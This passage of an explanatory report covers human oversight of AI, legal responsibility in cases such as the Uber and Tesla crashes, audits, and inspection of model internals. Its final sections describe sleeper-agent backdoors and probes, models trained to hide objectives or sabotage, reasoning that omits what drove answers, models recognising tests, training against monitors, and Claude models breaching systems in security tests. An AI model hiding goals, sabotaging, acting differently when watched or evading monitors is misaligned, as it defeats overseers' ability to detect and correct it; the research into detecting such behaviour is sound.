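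Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each independently makes a particular mistake 10% of the time, both will make it 1% of the time. If they share a flaw from similar training, both could make it up to 10% of the time.

The developers took shortcuts on only some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, and eventually called them imperfect but necessary. The interviews can't establish how risky the shortcuts were, because nobody measured how many errors got through. Developers who give agents longer tasks have more to review, and probably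 rely on the shortcuts more.

Checking everything may not work well either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may keep overseers motivated but seems a poor way to find errors.

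### Who feels responsible when the drone crashes

An organisation can make oversight easier by letting an AI narrow the overseer's options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes overseers' sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound warned them of a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later they saw six possible actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

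Participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or one, depending on their group, because a simulated AI had blocked the rest as unsafe. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never blocked it. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for that crash.

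People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

The results for the AI are less clear. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ between groups, but the full results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ.

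Participants with one option also saved the drone more often in the first nine videos, but only because that option was always right. A system acting alone would have done at least as well, since participants could do no better than press the one available button. When the AI narrowed the six options to two, accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, people restricted to one option found the work less meaningful than those with two or six, and the gap grew over time. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more independent also made better decisions, although doing well may have made them feel more independent.

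Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. The last video is a reason for caution, because people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one, even though nobody could have saved the drone. Presumably they thought another action might have worked. So people's sense of responsibility seems to depend on how much choice they appear to have, even when none of their choices can make a difference. The researchers warn that a company could exploit this by adding useless buttons.

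The experiment has other limits. The participants weren't professional drone overseers, nothing real was at stake, and the ratings came from a single crash after nine videos in which the AI had never blocked the right action. Participants also did not rate the responsibility of the company running the drone.

### Knowing enough and having real influence

Faas and colleagues use two conditions from philosophy to judge whether an overseer is responsible, rather than whether they feel responsible. The overseer must understand the situation well enough, and their actions must have caused or contributed to the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use similar conditions to define effective oversight. An effective overseer knows what could go wrong and what would prevent it, has the power to make a real difference, and wants to reduce the risk. They must also be in control of themselves, which rules out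 someone too bored to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer with enough knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible, and that one who also has good intentions is effective.

These conditions can be applied to an overseer who can only approve, such as a bank employee who has to approve every loan decision an AI makes.

- If the only button is "approve", the employee has no real influence. They may be certain that a decision is wrong, but the bank will carry it out anyway.
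- If there is a "reject" button but the bank ignores it, nothing has changed. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work.
- If "reject" sends the application to a colleague for a fresh decision, the employee has real influence, even though there are still only two buttons.

The power to overrule an AI doesn't help an employee catch its errors unless they know enough to judge its decisions. If they see only a name and a score, they may be unable to tell good decisions from bad ones. An employee who rejects 10% of decisions at random will, on average, catch only 10% of the errors, and if 5% of the AI's decisions are wrong, only 5% of the rejections will be right.

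People who lack official influence over an AI system's decisions may find another way to influence them. Faas, Bergs and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. Some began manipulating the data to change its decisions. This gave them back some control, but it would mislead anyone who later relied on the system's records to work out what went wrong.

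Gaube and colleagues turn the two conditions into practical questions. To know enough, overseers need the right information in time and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To have real influence, they need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action that addresses the risk. The researchers tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them spot gaps in who was responsible for what, but they have not yet shown that using it reduces harm.

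*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling a system must not damage the overseer's career, and that training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. An organisation could also mix such cases into everyday work to measure both quantities from signal detection theory. It would need about 80 planted errors to estimate a 70% catch rate to within ten percentage points. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time would take about 16,000 outputs to produce that many errors naturally. But the planted errors must resemble real ones, and overseers who expect them may become more suspicious than usual.

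Another approach is to involve people only when the system is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For some tasks, people choose more accurately from these short lists than from all the possible answers. This method spares people from having to approve the easy cases, but nobody will catch the error if the only answer in the set is wrong.

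Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be impossible for systems made up of many interacting agents. Such systems may need limits, set before deployment, on what they can do.

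## How courts, regulators and auditors judge AI failures

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to look for bleeding in brain scans. The software misses a bleed, the radiologist approves its report, and the patient dies. A court or regulator may then have to judge the software, the people who used it, or whether the developer followed its own safety procedures, depending on the law involved.

### Three legal standards for one missed bleed

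Under *product liability*, the patient's family would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect contributed to the death, but in principle they wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a corrupted copy of the software. A design defect affects every copy, and courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The third kind is an inadequate warning, for instance if the developer knew that the software missed small bleeds and didn't tell hospitals. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

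*Negligence* is about conduct. The hospital is liable if it took less care than a reasonable hospital would have and this caused the death. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second radiologist could read every scan for $50, and the loss from a death is $10 million. If one second reading in 400,000 would save a life, each reading is worth $25 and the hospital can reasonably skip it. If one in 100,000 would save a life, each reading is worth $100 and skipping it is negligent. P is the probability as it looked beforehand, so the formula tests the quality of the decision.

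*Safety-framework laws* set rules for procedures and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

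| Standard | What the judge examines | Question about the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The product | Would a reasonable alternative design have found the bleed? |
| Negligence | Conduct | Should the hospital have paid for a second reading? |
| Safety-framework law | Procedures and reports | Did the developer follow its published framework and report what it had to? |

Even if the software used a frontier model, the patient's death probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries caused by losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. The state could therefore fine a developer for failing to report a deception that hurt no one, but might have no grounds under SB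 53 to fine it over the missed bleed.

In liability cases, courts rarely see bad decisions that turned out well, because people usually can't sue unless someone was harmed. A hospital that carelessly skipped second readings for years but, by luck, harmed no one would pay no damages.

More than one legal standard can apply to the same failure. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) apply product liability to developers, negligence to the institutions that deploy AI, and contributory negligence (carelessness by the injured person) to users. They argue that the AI itself cannot be responsible, and that courts instead ask who made which decisions and what duties they had.

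### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

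- About 6 seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down towards the place where she had put her phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.
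- At 3.9 seconds, the car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. Once a crash was unavoidable, it wouldn't brake hard just to soften the impact.
- About 1 second before the impact, Vasquez looked up. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

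The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. But her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

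Uber had also removed safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Later tests suggested that a standard Volvo might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. He also thought that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because testing was going well. Vasquez and Uber both seem to have taken good results as evidence that less checking was safe. But at 95% confidence, 73 trips without a crash don't rule out a crash risk as high as one in 25 per trip.

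### What the safety board and the prosecutors concluded

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the *probable cause*. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

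Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the board voted 3–0 for this wording of the probable cause, although its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. Visual Expert, an accident-analysis site, objects that the probable cause focuses on Vasquez, the driver, despite what the board found about Uber.

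The objection has some force. In Chockler and Halpern's account, responsibility depends on whether acting differently would have changed the outcome, and several changes might have prevented this crash. The evidence against Vasquez is a little stronger, because the NTSB thought an attentive operator would *likely* have had time to react, while the Volvo's brakes only *might* have prevented the crash. But that difference in certainty doesn't explain why one party's failure is a "cause" and the other's a "contribution".

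However, the NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. It addressed one of its six recommendations to Uber and the other five to regulators and an association of state vehicle officials. Uber had already returned to two operators per car, restored the Volvo's braking and started monitoring operators' attention in real time.

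In the criminal case, by contrast, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Sheila Polk was the county attorney in another county, which received the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before and wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. She sent the letter in March 2019, more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture.

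Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years of supervised probation. At the hearing her lawyer said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

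Both accounts can be true. Vasquez made a bad decision by looking away, whatever happened next, and Uber made one by relying on a single unsupervised person, even if most operators stayed alert. The NTSB examined both decisions in detail, but no jury compared them because of the plea.

### The jury that divided fault between Tesla and a driver

A jury did make such a comparison after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and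 control speed but requires the driver to pay attention.

Fortune (2025) reports that Benavides's family and Angulo sued McGee separately and settled with him. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists their four claims against Tesla as defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two before the trial.

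The design claim rested on three alleged defects, which Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* summarises:

- If a driver ignored warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot switched off, but the driver could turn it back on at once by shifting into park and then back into drive.
- Tesla designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
- Autopilot neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

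Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and he admitted that he hadn't been driving safely. But as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters, Bloom ruled that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, especially since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. A jury could therefore consider whether the design had encouraged that expectation. Tesla was in effect arguing that McGee, as Autopilot's overseer, could have prevented the crash, while the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had helped to mislead him about when he needed to step in.

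In August 2025 the eight jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. They found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that they valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant's conduct rather than compensate for harm, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

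The division of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owes. The rest reflects the jury's view of how badly the company behaved. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard the evidence about data, some of Elon Musk's statements, or evidence about other accidents that Tesla considered too different from this one.

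Tesla also disputes the size of the $200 million punitive award. It argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a company actually has to pay, which would limit them to about $128 million here. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensation, the award would be well below it.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was pending in November 2026. Tesla still blames McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

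### Does blame fall on the nearest human?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having only limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

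The Uber prosecution fits part of this description. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and prosecutors ruled out charges against the company early on. But Elish describes people who get more blame than their control justifies, and Vasquez had time to prevent the crash. She can still be called a crumple zone on the grounds that Uber gave her a task people are known to do badly and then didn't check whether she was doing it. That supports dividing the blame between her and Uber.

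The jury in the Tesla case assigned the driver twice as much fault as the company. This isn't clear evidence of misplaced blame on the nearest human, because the driver had admitted to careless driving. The verdict has also so far left Tesla owing a very large sum. The plaintiffs had a strong incentive to examine Tesla's design decisions, but no one had a similar incentive in Uber's criminal case once Polk had cleared the company.

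An earlier verdict appears to fit Elish's argument better. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury put no blame on Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the driver in that case had been drinking, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Jurors may be more willing to blame the manufacturer as well as the driver when the person seeking compensation did nothing wrong.

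These two well-known cases suggest that whether operators take the blame for others depends on the kind of proceeding, and in particular on whether anyone has the power and a reason to investigate the company. The cases can't show how often operators take the blame for others.

### Hindsight and advice in the courtroom

Courts usually know about the harm before they judge the conduct, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how this bias affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided, as if at a planning hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others heard parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. In the first group, 24% favored the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Telling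 jurors to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

Knowing the outcome can change a verdict under Learned Hand's formula. Suppose the hospital correctly estimated that one second reading in 400,000 would save a life. If knowing about the death makes a juror think the figure was one in 100,000, the juror would judge a reasonable decision negligent.

Professional judges can sometimes resist hindsight. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich found that judges who knew a police search had turned up evidence ruled similarly to judges who didn't know on whether the police had grounds for the search. That is a narrow legal question with many precedents, and judges have much less guidance in a negligence case about new software.

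A court can compare a person's decision with the AI advice they received, which gives it another piece of evidence. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it and giving unusual care. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Accepting AI advice therefore didn't generally lead participants to judge doctors more harshly.

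In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was used, 56% sided with the patient. That share was 73% when an AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

The increase isn't necessarily a bias, because software finding the bleed is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the software flags healthy scans, since a radiologist who has spent all day dismissing false alarms had less reason to believe this one. A court can't judge how strong the evidence is if it hears only about the one correct alarm.

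The public doesn't always blame people for rejecting an algorithm's advice. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian. The researchers varied whether the judge had received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, both or neither, and asked 2,765 people how much they blamed the judge.

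Participants blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a judge who had no advice. They blamed a judge who overruled an algorithm's recommendation of jail about 6 points more. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but this didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge. The effects were small, and a second experiment found no significant difference in blame between judges who had an algorithm's advice and those who decided alone.

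Following the algorithm did not protect the judge, although Ozer and colleagues had expected it to. One reason may be that some participants thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm was giving up the duty to decide. The second experiment provided some evidence for this.

Judges might still act as though an algorithm protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues describe research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong. If so, they may be relying on protection that the public doesn't give them.

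The two studies of doctors are closer to liability law than the experiment on judges is, because participants had to consider whether a professional had met a standard of care. But all three used short written cases, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence with each other.

### When the law requires a human overseer

Some laws try to prevent failures by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

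These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company therefore has to check the amended timetable for its kind of system before treating Article 14 as binding.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

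1. Governments want to use algorithms for important decisions, although the algorithms make mistakes and can discriminate.
2. Policies allow this on the condition that a person oversees the algorithm.
3. Research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them.
4. The condition therefore gives false reassurance. It helps agencies to justify flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject, and lets them blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

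The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence for that step is mixed. Overseers often miss errors or overrule good advice, but recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations made its results fairer. Green's conclusion is strongest for systems that nobody would accept without an overseer, because their safety depends on that person.

Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, by the families of deceased patients. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, wrongly denied care, and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

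Even if that defence is accurate, it doesn't show whether the reviewers could and did correct the tool. A court would want to know how often they disagreed with it, and whether they were right when they did. Appeals can't settle this. If 1% of denials were appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, that would prove errors in only 0.9% of denials, and the true error rate could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%. Independent doctors could narrow this range by reviewing about 100 randomly chosen denials, which would give the error rate to within about ten percentage points.

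Green proposes that institutions demand evidence that oversight works. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that research supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's case.

This is a better rule than just requiring a human, because an agency with no evidence couldn't go ahead. Its value still depends on who runs the tests, because an agency that wants to use the system has a reason to plant easy errors or test its most motivated staff. Conditions also change, and an overseer who was alert during a two-week trial may have stopped paying attention a year later.

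### What an auditor can learn from procedures

Uber banned phone use in its test cars, had disciplinary and drug-testing policies, and pointed cameras at its operators. But the NTSB found that supervisors rarely watched the videos, and that Vasquez had never taken a drug test for Uber, even after the crash. Although drugs played no part in her driving, the missing tests were a sign that the company didn't enforce its own rules. An auditor who checked only whether the policies and cameras existed might have given Uber a good report.

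Finding the phone problem would have taken little work. If operators were using their phones on just 5% of trips, an auditor who watched videos from 59 random trips would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one operator doing it.

An Uber operator could have followed every rule and still become less attentive, because watching a reliable system for hours is hard. Even perfect compliance therefore wouldn't have shown that Uber's procedures were good enough. To find out whether one operator was enough, an auditor would have needed to measure how quickly operators noticed hazards and took over.

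The same limit applies to audits of frontier developers. An auditor can conclude from documents and records that a company has a safety framework, ran the tests it promised, and perhaps reported incidents on time. This is useful because a company that skips its own tests has little basis for saying that its model is safe. But the auditor can't conclude from those records that the tests would detect a dangerous model, or that the risk is low. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks also give them a reason to promise less. An auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with its promises could give a company with a vague framework a better report than one with a demanding framework.

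## What inspecting the model itself adds

An auditor who checks whether a developer kept its promises learns about the model only indirectly. *Direct inspection* means examining a model's written reasoning, action logs or internal computations, rather than only its outputs and their effects. Researchers also search training data for the source of a behaviour.

Each kind of evidence suits a different question. For the delivery robot that crossed on red in Tallinn, for example, a log could show whether its software had registered a green light.

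| Evidence | What it can show | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the system did, and what information reached it | Was the decision reasonable, given that information? |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before acting | Did it consider the risk? |
| Activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) | Information the model registered but did not write down | Does the written reasoning leave something out? |
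| Training data | Examples that may have taught the behaviour | Could the developer have foreseen or prevented it? |

A judge with access to the model can also rerun it from a chosen moment with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human driver. Rerunning it shows which facts the behaviour depended on.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. Wen and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. It works as follows:

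1. The researchers write two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. In one text the assistant answers no, and in the other it answers yes.
2. They run the model on both texts and record its activations at a middle layer, one of the stages through which a model processes text.
3. They subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction that separates the two answers.
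4. They record the activations for a program the model has written, multiply each number by the matching number in the direction, and add up the results. A high total means that the activations resemble those for "no".
5. They flag programs whose totals exceed a threshold.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), the direction is their difference, (2, −1). A program with activations (4, 1) then scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the first program is more suspicious.

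This probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, meaning that a randomly chosen flawed program has a 99.3% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 50%. Most of the probe's alarms could still be wrong if flawed programs are rare. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of sound programs catches about 87% of flawed ones. When only one program in 1,000 is flawed, about 8% of the alarms at that threshold are right.

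Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the model that had become better at getting wrong programs past human judges. Nobody had planted the flaws in these programs. The researchers replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. This probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the unplanned flaws.

One likely reason is that the sleeper agent's activations contain a sign of the trigger, which a probe can detect. When a model makes a mistake in a program, its activations may contain no sign of the mistake. A probe may help to catch a model that hides information present in its activations, but it can't reveal an error that isn't represented there.

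### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit is more open-ended than a probe, which tests for one pattern that researchers have chosen in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was.

The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as liking recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that these odd behaviours all come from the model exploiting what it has learned about the errors of reward models.

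*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this experiment, replacing the human teams with an AI auditor that had a new tool made from two copies of the model under audit. One copy turns the model's activations into a description in English, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The two copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, on the theory that a description that allows this must contain much of the information in the activations. After training, the tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

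That training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they sometimes include invented details. But there is some evidence that they reflect what drives the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added these to the model's own. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

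The table combines the human results with the AI auditor's success rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same research.

| Auditor | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Model internals and training data | 3 of 3 |
| Human team | Messages only | 0 of 1 |
| AI auditor | Other inspection tools, no training data | Under 3% |
| AI auditor | Descriptions of activations, no training data | 12% to 15% |

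The new tool helped, but the auditor still usually failed. If runs are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time, but someone then has to recognise the right report among the ten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old scheme undervalued it. This change probably favoured the new tool.

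More access didn't always help the AI auditor. When it could search only the texts from the model's initial training, it often looked up "reward model" and found the fake Oxford documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it expected to find the cause there and spent its time on that data instead.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. Their AI auditor could always chat with the model. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

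| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages in many varied situations | 53.2% |
| Supplying many varied openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Altering its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools needs access to activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more robustly against confessing, they made the auditor slightly less successful. Altering activations to make the models more honest lowered success because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed false leads. The auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same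 evidence.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Three successes are also weak evidence, since a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row 5% of the time.

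### Does written reasoning show why a model acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes no special tools. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how much this reasoning leaves out by adding hints to test questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A judge who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

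Anthropic reported a 2026 measurement of how often Claude shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use of the chatbot. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

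These figures are less certain than those from the hint experiment, where the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Nobody can observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. But in a test involving blackmail, it picked up less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

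Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid triggering the alarm while keeping the behaviour the alarm was meant to detect.

### When Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

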